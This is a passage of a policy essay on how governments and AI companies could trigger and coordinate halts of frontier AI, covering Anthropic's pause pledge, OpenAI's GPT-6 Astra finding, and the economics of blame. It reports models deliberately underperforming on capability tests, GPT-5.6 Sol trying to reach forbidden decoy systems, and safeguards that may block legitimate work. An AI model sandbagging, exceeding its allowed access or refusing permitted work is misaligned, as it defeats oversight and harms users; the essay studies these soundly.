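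The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the first signers. Fortune (2026) adds the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. A copy of the list saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier* has 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. The software developer Willison noted that the total soon reached 1,324.

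Two years earlier, The Hill reported on a letter about AI risk from only 13 current and former employees of such companies, six of them anonymous. Those signers wanted something different, the freedom to criticise their employers, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. Still, it had become easier to express concern in public. Nearly a quarter of the first signers in 2026 withheld their names, which may mean that some still expected to face consequences for signing.

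The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signers did not ask anyone to stop, whereas CNN reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development. If two news organisations read the same short public text so differently, a rival company might also be unsure what the signers were ready to do.

More talk and some separate pauses followed the statement, but no companies halted together. Altman said the next day that he had discussed the need to slow down. On 4 September, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together on pacing. Amodei's essay supporting this came eight days later. OpenAI paused some training in August and again in September, and Anthropic announced in November that it would delay its next model.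 The Hugging Face break-in could explain the August pause even if the statement had no effect. OpenAI said it did not know whether other laboratories applied standards comparable to its own, which is similar to the companies' position in the three-company example before the auditor speaks.

By August, the concern was close to common knowledge. Everyone at these companies could see that senior colleagues and rivals were worried, and could see that the others saw it too.

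Agreement on the danger was much weaker. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, but thezvi quotes it as saying that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which could mean the distant future. Around the same time, other AI companies backed a letter in favour of open-weights models, which anyone can download. Anthropic did not sign it and responded by warning about misuse for cyberattacks and biological attacks.

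An agreement to stop would have to name the companies, the activities, the warning sign that would trigger the halt, and the date. The statement contained none of these. It was a request for the tools that would make such an agreement workable. thezvi thinks this request ought to be uncontroversial because the tools would be needed in so many possible futures.

Companies can agree to stop without agreeing on the danger. People often leave a building when the alarm sounds, even if they doubt there is a fire. Similarly, a company can promise to halt after a failed test, even if it thinks the failure would probably mean nothing, as long as its rivals make the same promise.

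### Could an official trigger be the missing alarm?

Grace's account of student dormitories suggests that rules set in advance could get people to act on a warning. When a fire alarm sounds, students go outside because the university requires it, and staying put means an argument with the campus police. Whoever wrote the rule did so calmly, before there was any smoke, and risked no embarrassment. For AI, she similarly recommends choosing measurable benchmarks early, getting respected authorities to back them, and settling what precautions follow. Companies could then still disagree about what a test result means, because they would only have to agree that a benchmark had been reached.

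Companies would believe a warning only if it reached all of them at once, in public and with reasons. Lutnick's letter in June was addressed to one company and gave no reasons. Other developers soon heard about it but couldn't tell what finding would lead to a halt of their own models.

Companies would also need practice. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people react to fire alarms partly because schools have drilled them since childhood. A drill for AI companies might have them all pause one unimportant training run on a test signal, then show each other's inspectors that they had. Inspection matters as much as the signal, because without it a company can only guess whether its rivals have stopped.

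Ideally, the person raising the alarm would have nothing to gain from it. The June order came from a government already in dispute with Anthropic, which gave observers a reason to doubt its motives. Repeated needless halts would also reduce trust somewhat. An alarm that everyone obeys can still be wrong. Grace observes that dormitory alarms are no more reliable than the students as a guide to whether burnt toast calls for the fire brigade. When a shared alarm is false, every company stops unnecessarily.

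If the official can punish companies that carry on, the alarm becomes an order, which can work even in a prisoner's dilemma. But an American order would not bind a fourth company in China. If that company carried on, the other three would suffer the losses from halting while much of the danger remained, and each would have good reason to press Washington to lift the order.

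## Should triggers be fixed in advance or left to judgement?

A pre-specified trigger states in advance what evidence will lead to what consequence. A legislature, regulator or company can write one, or it can leave an official to judge each case, as Lutnick did in June 2026 without any published standard.

### Rules and standards

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow treated this choice in 1992 as a question of timing. Lawmakers settle what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a judge or official settles what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Among the powers to halt AI, the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of ten deaths is a rule, and the European Commission's power to act where "necessary and appropriate" is a standard.

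Rules take more work to write, because the drafters have to think through cases that may never arise. Standards take more work to apply, because somebody has to think through each case afresh and the people affected have to guess the outcome. Kaplow concluded that rules suit situations that come up often, while standards suit rare and varied ones. Halts on frontier AI should be rare, so his argument seems to favour standards.

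An official who applies a standard to a halt has to work out what it requires during an emergency, when there is least time to think. A developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards for next year's model also needs to know what would trigger a halt. Kaplow argued that rules don't have to be crude, since a long rule with many conditions can fit the facts as closely as a standard can.

### Why decide before the alarm?

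The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 why a government may do better by binding itself to a rule in advance. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, so the government announces that it won't build dams to protect any. People foresee that once the houses are there, the government will build the dams because that is better than letting the houses flood, so they build anyway. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that was best at the start is no longer best once people have acted.

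The same thing can happen with a halt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt costs 100 and a disaster costs 1,000, so the action threshold is 10%. A model without good safeguards has an 8% chance of causing the disaster. Safeguards costing 20 would lower that to 1%. An official who decides on the day sees that 8% is below the threshold and lets the model run, at an expected loss of 80. The developer foresees this and skips the safeguards. If a rule required a halt at 5%, the developer would build the safeguards to avoid it, and the expected loss would be 30 (20 for the safeguards and 10 for the remaining risk). The official who calculates correctly on the day therefore does worse than one bound by a rule that looks too strict. The rule works only if the developer believes the halt would follow.

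A company can have the same problem with its own promises. A promise to stop is easy to keep while no model is near the danger point, but it becomes harder when a finished model is ready to sell and a rival is about to release its own.

Outsiders can also check whether a written trigger has been weakened, because weakening it means changing the text, and anyone can compare the two versions. An official's idea of what is dangerous can drift over several years without leaving such a record.

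### What fixed triggers get wrong

People who fix triggers in advance may list the wrong dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, but promised only "ongoing assessments" for cyberattacks. The version rewritten in February 2026 still had no row for cyberattacks in its main table of thresholds. Four months later, the government cited cyber capability as its reason for acting against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had already used its own judgement to limit Mythos 5 to trusted partners, which covered a danger its table had missed.

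A trigger can also fire too early. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, treated an early ability to replicate autonomously as a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later the company decided that the level of ability it had chosen didn't require those safeguards, and used it to prompt further testing instead. It also found that a fixed three-month testing schedule pushed staff towards frequent tests rather than thorough ones.

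Fixed triggers can also be gamed, because a company that knows the exact test can train a model to do badly on it. The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, says in *How to pace the US frontier* that auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested skill and searching the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. An official with discretion can respond to a trick that nobody foresaw without waiting for the trigger to be amended.

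### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy is the best-documented attempt to bind a developer in advance. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 version, which implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. By May 2025 the wording was more exact. Anthropic promised that "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" if a model in pretraining matched one that needed that standard's stronger protection against theft.

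Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, commits the company to delaying development in only two situations, both involving models able to compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it will delay until its own safeguards are as good.

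The table compares the two versions when a model has reached the relevant threshold and its safeguards aren't ready.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | May 2025 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| None is close behind | Pause | Delay |
| All those with comparable models have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| One is going ahead without safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own requirements | No promise to delay |
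| It can't tell | Pause | No promise to delay |

The third row shows that the old pledge was weaker than many people remember. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic's executives could also approve interim protections, and the company expected that, with these in place, it would rarely need stronger restrictions.

The most important change is in the fourth row. Under the old policy Anthropic would pause unless it had a reason to carry on, and under the new one it carries on unless it has evidence for a delay. The company accepts that in many cases it won't have enough information to know which situation it is in, so it may often follow the default.

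Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results.
- Governments had moved slowly and turned their attention towards competitiveness.
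- One company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. A report by the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

These came from the worry that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition".

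Critics objected mostly to the broken promise. Williams and Freund confirm in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy included a commitment to pause. In a discussion of the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to a mast, as Odysseus had his crew do to him before he heard the Sirens. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the company has basically given up hard commitments in favour of arguments it finds reasonable.

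Time inconsistency explains only part of this. Anthropic's tests had failed to settle whether a model had crossed a line, and it is sensible to change a policy in response to new evidence. Competition is a weaker excuse, because the company had foreseen it and dealt with it in the footnote. Anthropic also conceded in February that no rival had yet forced the choice it feared. But it could have kept the pledge and quietly defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet. Instead it changed the text openly, which allowed critics to object.

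A company isn't firmly bound by requirements it can narrow just as they begin to apply. Anthropic's board could change the policy whenever the chief executive and the officer responsible for it proposed a change, after consulting a trust that had no veto. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic removed employees with advanced access to its systems from the list of attackers those safeguards had to stop. It argued that misuse by outsiders was the larger danger, which may well be true.

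Anthropic credits the old pledge with pushing staff to build better filters against biological and chemical misuse, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Dropping the pledge did not end pauses. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and in November it delayed its next model without citing any trigger.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

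OpenAI kept its trigger, which made it possible to test what happens when a trigger is met. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches the High level of a dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

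The trigger fired quickly. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August, after a few days of test results and expert assessments, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It told the public the next day. On 1 September, after more tests, it confirmed that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first finding and two days after the confirmation.

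OpenAI restricted some internal work on Astra and paused part of its training programme. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that OpenAI strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring, then gave Astra difficult tasks to see whether it would try to access forbidden systems. Astra kept to its task, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach decoy targets in 56% of comparable tests. OpenAI at first offered Astra's advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers.

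The released model refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the new protections might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI seems to have followed its framework, but the framework left the main decision open. It fixed the capability level in advance, while the consequence depended on how OpenAI interpreted the word "sufficiently". Astra failed to refuse about one in twelve prohibited requests, so a rule requiring a 90% refusal rate would have allowed the release and one requiring 99% would have stopped it. OpenAI itself judged the protections good enough while it was rewriting the framework.

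Discretion may have led to the right decision. It let OpenAI respond to the particular weaknesses it found, and a fixed ban on Critical models would have kept a useful tool from defenders. The fixed part of the trigger also helped, by prompting a public warning a month before release. But the episode is poor evidence that a trigger fixed in advance can stop a release the company wants to make.

### Proposals for setting the limit

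A conditional pause is the design closest to Anthropic's old pledge, except that a government would impose it. Developers would stop when a model reaches a set score on standard tests, with a margin for error, and resume once they can show that the danger won't arise. The trigger might be a model succeeding at 80% of the steps it needs to copy itself and survive without human help. Supporters prefer this to stopping at today's level because safety researchers can study stronger models first, and because more people will accept a halt that depends on evidence of danger. However, a company could manipulate it in more ways than a flat ban, and it depends on tests whose results may be unclear.

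The AI Futures Project proposes that companies be allowed to use a model for AI research only if its training finished at least nine months earlier. This limit needs no capability test, and auditors can check a date much more easily than a capability. Under this rule, the three internal models that Anthropic finished between July and October 2026 would have become available to its researchers between April and July 2027, and the public could have used them sooner. The rule would slow companies most if AI was greatly accelerating research, so people who doubt that acceleration have less reason to oppose it. But auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, and any exemption for safety work would give companies a reason to relabel other work as safety work.

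AI Futures Project also describes a capability limit for research models, and a ceiling on risk that outside assessors would apply by judgement, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month for each company. That figure is less cautious than it sounds, because three companies each running a 1% risk every month would together reach about 40% in 17 months. The group still considers a well-run risk ceiling the best option, because assessors could make a company withdraw one badly behaved model without slowing everything else. But it wants to begin with simpler limits that apply to every company alike, such as limits on computing or a model's age, since companies would put pressure on the assessors and a hostile government could use the assessors' judgements to punish a company it disliked.

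A "breakout time" limit is based on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the limit would be low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need two or three years to get from permitted models to gravely dangerous ones. AI systems help to build their successors, so progress may be fastest just before the danger point, and a limit set just below that point might leave no time to catch a company that broke it. The authority could lower the limit if someone published a better training method, and could even order companies to destroy existing models.

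Breakout time, meaning the time left before dangerous AI arrives, is a better target than a raw score because it allows for the time that governments need to react. Unfortunately, nobody can measure it. Inspectors could count Iran's centrifuges to help estimate how soon it could build a bomb, but breakout time for AI is a forecast on which experts differ by years. Anyone who thinks dangerous AI is only a year or two away must conclude that today's models already exceed the limit. On that view, the trigger would fire on the day it became law, and disputes over whether it had been met would still be disputes about the forecast.

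Waiting for a milestone has a similar weakness. The AI Futures Project would start strict limits when AI can do all of a company's software engineering. It warns that by the time people agree this has happened, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones.

### A presumptive trigger, worked through

A presumptive trigger combines a rule with judgement. The evidence starts a halt automatically, but a named person can override it by giving written reasons. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts already works this way on a small scale. Similarly, Anthropic's 2025 policy presumed that a model had crossed a threshold unless the company could show it was safely below it.

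A version for governments might have these terms. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| What fires? | The developer or an approved outside tester reports that it cannot rule out a listed capability, or confirms one |
| What stops by default? | Within 24 hours, all training, use and release of that model, except for safety tests |
| For how long? | 14 days from the report, unless the official extends it in writing |
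| Who may override? | One named official, for all or part of the halt |
| When are reasons due? | Within 48 hours of the override, or the halt resumes |
| Who reads them? | The responsible committees of Congress and an outside testing body, which see the full evidence; the public gets a summary within 30 days |

Under these terms, OpenAI's finding on 6 August would have stopped work on Astra until 20 August, whereas OpenAI actually continued developing the model under tighter controls. The confirmation on 1 September would have started a second halt until 15 September. To allow the release on 3 September, the official, who would be outside OpenAI, would have had to explain in writing why refusing 91.5% of prohibited requests was enough. There may have been a good explanation, and others could have checked it.

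The override reduces the harm done by a trigger that fires too often. In the earlier example, a test flagged 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones. If the official overrides 80% of the false alarms and 20% of the true ones, nearly 80 safe models and about four dangerous ones go back into use, while about 20 safe models and 14 dangerous ones stay halted.

Those figures assume that the official studies each case. After dozens of false alarms, an official might override almost every halt and give the same few sentences as the reason. If the official overrode 95% of all halts this way, only one of the 18 dangerous models would stay halted. The readers are supposed to prevent this, so they need to see both the evidence and the official's account of it, and to compare past overrides with what happened later. A determined official can still ignore them if all they can do is complain.

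Irreversible damage could also occur within the 48 hours allowed for giving reasons. A company could publish a model's weights as soon as the official lifted the halt, and no later order could recall them. An override that permits a release should therefore take effect only after someone has had time to read the reasons.

A developer might avoid setting off the trigger. It could claim on thin evidence to have ruled out a capability, or put off the test until the model was finished. Fixed testing dates and outside testers would make both harder. The government might also weaken the list of capabilities just before an important model reached it, as Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it applied. A delay of, say, 90 days before any weaker trigger took effect would protect against a hurried change, though a legislature could still repeal the delay.

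The hardest case is a danger that nobody listed, because no trigger fires and the company can cite its clean record as proof that the model is safe. An official would still need the power to order a halt on judgement alone, and would have to give written reasons to the same readers by the same deadline.

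## Why might officials hold back from ordering a halt?

An official who orders a halt on frontier AI has to answer for it. Within hours, customers lose a service and a company loses sales, and both can complain. If the halt prevents a disaster, nobody sees the disaster. The official may therefore expect more blame for a needless halt than for missing a danger that others missed too, a difference called blame asymmetry.

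### What voters punish and reward

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones. He traced this to voters' "negativity bias", meaning that losses affect them more than gains do. Politicians respond by keeping awkward questions off the agenda, finding scapegoats or passing the decision to someone else.

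Halting over a false alarm and missing a real danger both cause losses. Which way an official leans depends on which loss people will notice and trace back to the official.

Research on natural disasters suggests that voters notice prevention less than relief. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, allowing for lasting differences between counties and national swings in each election. Where relief spending after disasters rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no significant effect on votes, although each dollar prevented an estimated $15 of future damage. The government spent about $3 billion a year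 on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

One explanation in the study is that voters can't observe how bad a disaster would have been without the preparations. That would apply to a halt too, but the study's data give more support to a different explanation. Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops. Like spending on preparation, relief that helped whole communities, such as money for clearing debris, gained no votes. The study also measured a lack of reward for prevention, whereas an official who orders a halt has to worry about being punished for it.

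Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't value prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Spending more on prevention gained an imaginary governor seeking re-election 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief, even though the researchers told respondents it meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Referendum results give the survey some support, since voters approved 9 of 11 state measures on disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022.

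Both findings can be true, because survey respondents were told what the governor had done, while voters in the county study had to find out for themselves. An official who publicizes preventive work might therefore get credit for it. But a halt is harder to show to voters than a flood wall, and nobody in the survey had to give up a product they used every day.

Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that Short, one of the researchers, tells officials a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, the project is bipartisan and they explain that it will avoid catastrophic losses. The June letter to Anthropic gave no explanation, and a halt on the whole industry would currently have little bipartisan support.

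Officials may also expect more blame than they would get. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. Correcting that belief might make officials bolder, but it might not be enough, because voters also have to judge an official's motives. Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019) presents a mathematical model in which voters don't know politicians' motives. Fully rational voters in the model are certain that politicians spend too little on prevention, but still re-elect them at very high rates. Outsiders also had difficulty judging the motives behind the June directive.

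### When the official's threshold differs from the public's

The action threshold weighs the public's costs. An official who cares only about blame would weigh something else. Let F be the blame for a false alarm and M the blame for a missed alarm. With these in place of the public's costs and benefits, the earlier formula makes a halt the safer choice for the official when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a halt is in the public interest when the probability of danger is above 10%. An official who expects as much blame for an unnecessary halt as for a missed danger waits until the probability reaches 50%. Between 10% and 50%, a halt is warranted but the official doesn't order one. An alarm that indicates a 15.5% chance of danger falls in this range.

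The formula holds only if people can eventually recognise a justified halt. If the danger never becomes visible, every halt looks needless, and the official takes the blame F even for a correct one. Halting is then safer for the official only when p is above F / M.

| Blame for a missed alarm, compared with a false alarm | Official's threshold if people recognise a justified halt | Official's threshold if every halt looks needless |
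|---|---|---|
| Nine times as much | 10% | 11% |
| Twice as much | 33% | 50% |
| Equal | 50% | Never halts |
| Half | 67% | Never halts |
| A quarter | 80% | Never halts |
| An eighth | 89% | Never halts |

A delay before the disaster moves an official down this table. If there is an even chance that the disaster will come only after the official has left office, the expected blame for missing it falls by half, and the threshold for ordering a halt rises from 50% to 67%. If a second agency also had the warning and would take half of the remaining blame, the threshold rises to 80%. If there is also an even chance that investigators can't show that a halt would have prevented the disaster, it rises to 89%.

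Shared responsibility has this effect only because responsibility for inaction is easier to share than responsibility for an order, which someone has to sign. If two officials shared responsibility equally for halts and for missed dangers, F and M would both halve and the threshold would stay at 50%.

Real officials presumably also care about the harm itself, which should bring their threshold closer to the public's. All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured F or M for an official deciding on an AI halt.

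### What leaders said about slowing down

An official who ordered a halt might be blamed in the terms used in the public argument of September 2026. After Amodei called for a slower pace, President Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Trump also dismissed the companies' concerns as "a hoax" in a live phone call with Jensen Huang. Huang, who considers the risks overblown, heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that frontier developers need.

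However, Altman and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with Amodei's concerns, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated support. Some members of Congress had gone further and introduced bills for a pause.

The argument about China makes a false alarm much more damaging for an official. Anyone who ordered a needless halt could expect the president to call it a gift to China, and the president can fire a cabinet secretary at any time. No one with comparable influence in the administration was warning officials that they could be blamed for doing too little.

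Each side also gave reasons why somebody else should act. Johnson wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer. Sacks, the Trump adviser, told the companies to "go ahead" and stop pretending they needed permission. Amodei had already argued in his essay that one company's voluntary action would not be enough, and asked governments to coordinate. This looks like what Weaver calls passing the buck, but public statements are poor evidence of motive. Someone who sincerely believed a halt would hand China a decisive lead would also oppose one, because they would consider C in the threshold formula very large.

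Sacks added that companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. If he is right, companies may have more to fear from missing a real danger than officials do, which would be a reason to expect companies to stop before officials order a halt.

### When blame favours stopping

Drug regulators are the usual counterexample to the claim that officials hold back. The economist Milton Friedman argued that blame makes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) too cautious, because an official who approves a drug that kills people will end up in the newspapers, while few will ever know about the patients who died because the official refused a good drug.

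Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide in the early 1960s because she wanted better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in countries that had allowed it, and President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in 1962. She got credit because the harm in those countries showed what approval would have done in the United States. An official who halts an AI model will rarely have such a comparison.

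Officials can also come to be blamed for being too cautious. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They drew attention to the people harmed by caution, and the agency later introduced quicker routes to approval.

Regulators are in a weaker position once a drug is on sale, because withdrawing it takes it away from people who already use it. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA had not ordered it off the market, despite earlier warning signs. American AI developers don't need a licence to release a model, so an official who wants to stop one usually has to act after people have started using it, as the FDA would have had to with Vioxx. Under a licensing system, the official could withhold approval before release, as Kelsey did with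 thalidomide.

The June 2026 directive is harder to explain this way, because the two models were already in use. But a false alarm carried unusually little political risk, since the order affected only one developer, which was already out of favour, and reportedly came from the president. The officials who took the companies' warning calls could also have faced severe blame for doing nothing if a cyberattack had followed within weeks. Three months later the same president rejected a slowdown of the whole industry, which would have had far more losers.

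Officials may also hold back when nobody else has ordered a halt, because ordering one would make them stand out. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash, in October 2018. After the second crash, most other countries grounded the plane before the FAA did, and by then the FAA stood out for letting it fly.

Fear of blame is therefore most likely to push a named official towards a halt when the official has received a warning on the record and the harm would come soon and be easy to trace. The push is stronger if few people would lose from the halt or if others have already stopped. None of these conditions is much evidence of whether the danger is real. An official who expected 99 times as much blame for missing a real danger as for a false alarm would order a halt at a 1% chance of danger. If a halt were worthwhile for the public only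 above a 10% chance, halts ordered between 1% and 10% would do more harm than good on average.

### What would reduce the asymmetry?

Governments could protect officials who order a halt in good faith. This protection would have to remove about 89% of the blame for a false alarm to lower the threshold in the model from 50% to 10%. Protection from lawsuits alone would remove far less than that, because federal officials already have broad immunity from personal damages claims over their official decisions. They have more reason to fear losing their jobs, so useful protection would mean a fixed term and limits on dismissal.

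Making it harder for the president to dismiss officials for a bad halt would make them much less accountable. They may order halts carelessly, or to favour one company over another. "Good faith" would have to exclude such favouritism, which is hard to prove. One safeguard would be to protect only officials who recorded their evidence and any personal or financial interest before giving the order.

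A duty to give written reasons for not acting raises M, because it makes a missed alarm easier to trace. It also gives a careful official a defence. But an official may order a halt simply to avoid writing those reasons, so the duty should apply equally to halts.

Under a default halt, an official has to act to let a model run, rather than to stop it. Weaver (2013) says in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* that such automatic measures appeal to politicians because unpopular changes happen later and leave them with "clean hands". This also weakens accountability, since the people who wrote the trigger may have left office by the time it takes effect. Politicians can also switch the mechanism off. Weaver reports that Swedish and German politicians softened automatic pension cuts before elections, and that American leaders backed away from automatic spending cuts due on 1 January 2013.

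Reviewers could also judge officials by what they knew at the time, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for companies. In the earlier example, more than five in six halts could prove needless under a policy that was right overall, so a reviewer who only counted false alarms would condemn a good official. Reviewers would also need to examine some decisions not to halt, including ones that led to no disaster, or they would notice only the mistakes that ended badly. Officials could escape blame under this standard by avoiding information, so reviewers should ask what an official could reasonably have found out, even though the answer would depend partly on hindsight.

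An official who openly accepted blame for a false alarm might lose less support than expected, and doing so requires no new law. In survey experiments reported in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022), elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought better of their leadership. However, the finding concerns elected leaders, and an appointed official needs the president's support more than the public's.

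Compensation would reduce the blame officials face for a halt, because fewer people would be left worse off. The US Department of Agriculture pays farmers for poultry it orders destroyed during bird flu outbreaks, which also encourages them to report sick birds early. A similar scheme for AI could pay customers who lost a service and developers whose safeguards had met the required standard. Paying every developer would weaken the incentive to build safeguards.

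Compensation for a needless halt could be enormous for a leading company, and somebody would have to decide whether the halt had been needless, which may remain unclear for years. If the money came from the official's own budget, this visible cost would make the official more hesitant to act. A general fund would avoid this, but taxpayers would then pay for the official's mistakes. A company that had accepted payment would also have less reason to challenge the order in court, where a judge might make the government disclose its evidence.

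## Should one person be able to order a halt, or must several agree?

One reason to require several officials to approve a halt is that an official who orders one alone takes all the blame. But each added approver is another person who can refuse. A concurrence rule states how many decision-makers, and which ones, must agree before a halt begins. The AI Kill Switch Act has a simple rule under which the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult two other officials but can act against their advice.

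### Three officials, three rules

Suppose three officials independently judge every alarm, and each backs a halt in 70% of cases where the danger is real and 10% of cases where it isn't. If any one of them can order a halt, a halt follows in 97.3% of cases where the danger is real, because all three miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But a halt also follows in 27.1% of false alarms, because all three hold back only 72.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

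The last two columns of the table show the total harm from missed dangers and needless halts if 100 of every 1,000 alarms are real. Harm is measured in needless halts, with each missed danger counted as 9 needless halts in one column and 99 in the other.

| Who must agree | Warranted halts ordered | Needless halts ordered | Total harm, ratio of 9 | Total harm, ratio of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single official decides | 70% | 10% | 360 | 3,060 |
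| Any one of three | 97.3% | 27.1% | 268 | 511 |
| Two of three | 78.4% | 2.8% | 220 | 2,164 |
| All three | 34.3% | 0.1% | 592 | 6,505 |

When two of three officials must agree, they order more of the warranted halts and fewer of the needless ones than a single official would, because one person's mistake no longer decides the outcome. Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates needless halts but misses about two real dangers in three.

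Whether to require one vote or two of three depends on what should happen when only one official is worried. In the example, exactly one official votes for a halt in 18.9 of the 100 real cases and 218.7 of the 900 others, so a lone vote means about an 8% chance of danger. That justifies a halt if the threshold for acting is 1%, but not if it is 10%. Two votes mean about a 64% chance, which justifies a halt at either threshold.

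### Polyarchies and hierarchies

The economists Sah and Stiglitz worked out the general theory in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985, published as a journal article in 1986). They compared two ways of choosing projects when everyone makes mistakes. In a polyarchy, any of several people can accept a project independently. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower office and then a higher office approve it. A polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones than a hierarchy does. If the "project" is a halt, a rule that lets any one person order it is a polyarchy, and a rule that requires everyone to agree is a hierarchy.

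When good and bad projects matter equally overall, the polyarchy does better if each person is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. The officials in the example meet this condition because they oppose 30% of warranted halts and back only 10% of needless ones. With two officials and a harm ratio of 9, letting either order a halt would cause 252 units of harm, while requiring both to agree would cause 468.

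A later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), covers the choices in between, where some number of a committee's members must agree. That number should be higher when bad projects are more common. For halts, this means requiring more agreement if most of the alarms that reach the officials are false. The number should also rise as the committee grows, though by less than the committee does. A rule that lets any one official order a halt could work for three officials but fail badly for thirty, who would together order about 96% of the needless halts proposed to them.

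These figures assume that officials behave the same way under every rule, which they probably wouldn't. Sah and Stiglitz found that people in a polyarchy should demand stronger evidence than people in a hierarchy, because no colleague will recheck what they accept. Suppose that the power to act alone made each official more careful, so that each backed 60% of warranted halts and 5% of needless ones. The any-one rule would then produce 93.6% of warranted halts and 14.3% of needless ones. At a ratio of 9, the total harm would be 186, less than under the two-of-three rule with the original rates.

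### When officials influence one another

Officials who read the same report tend to make the same mistake. They also take cues from one another's reactions, as the students in the smoke experiment did. Each cell in the next table gives the share of warranted halts that are ordered, then the share of needless halts that are ordered.

| How the officials judge | Any one | Two of three | All three |
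|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 97.3% / 27.1% | 78.4% / 2.8% | 34.3% / 0.1% |
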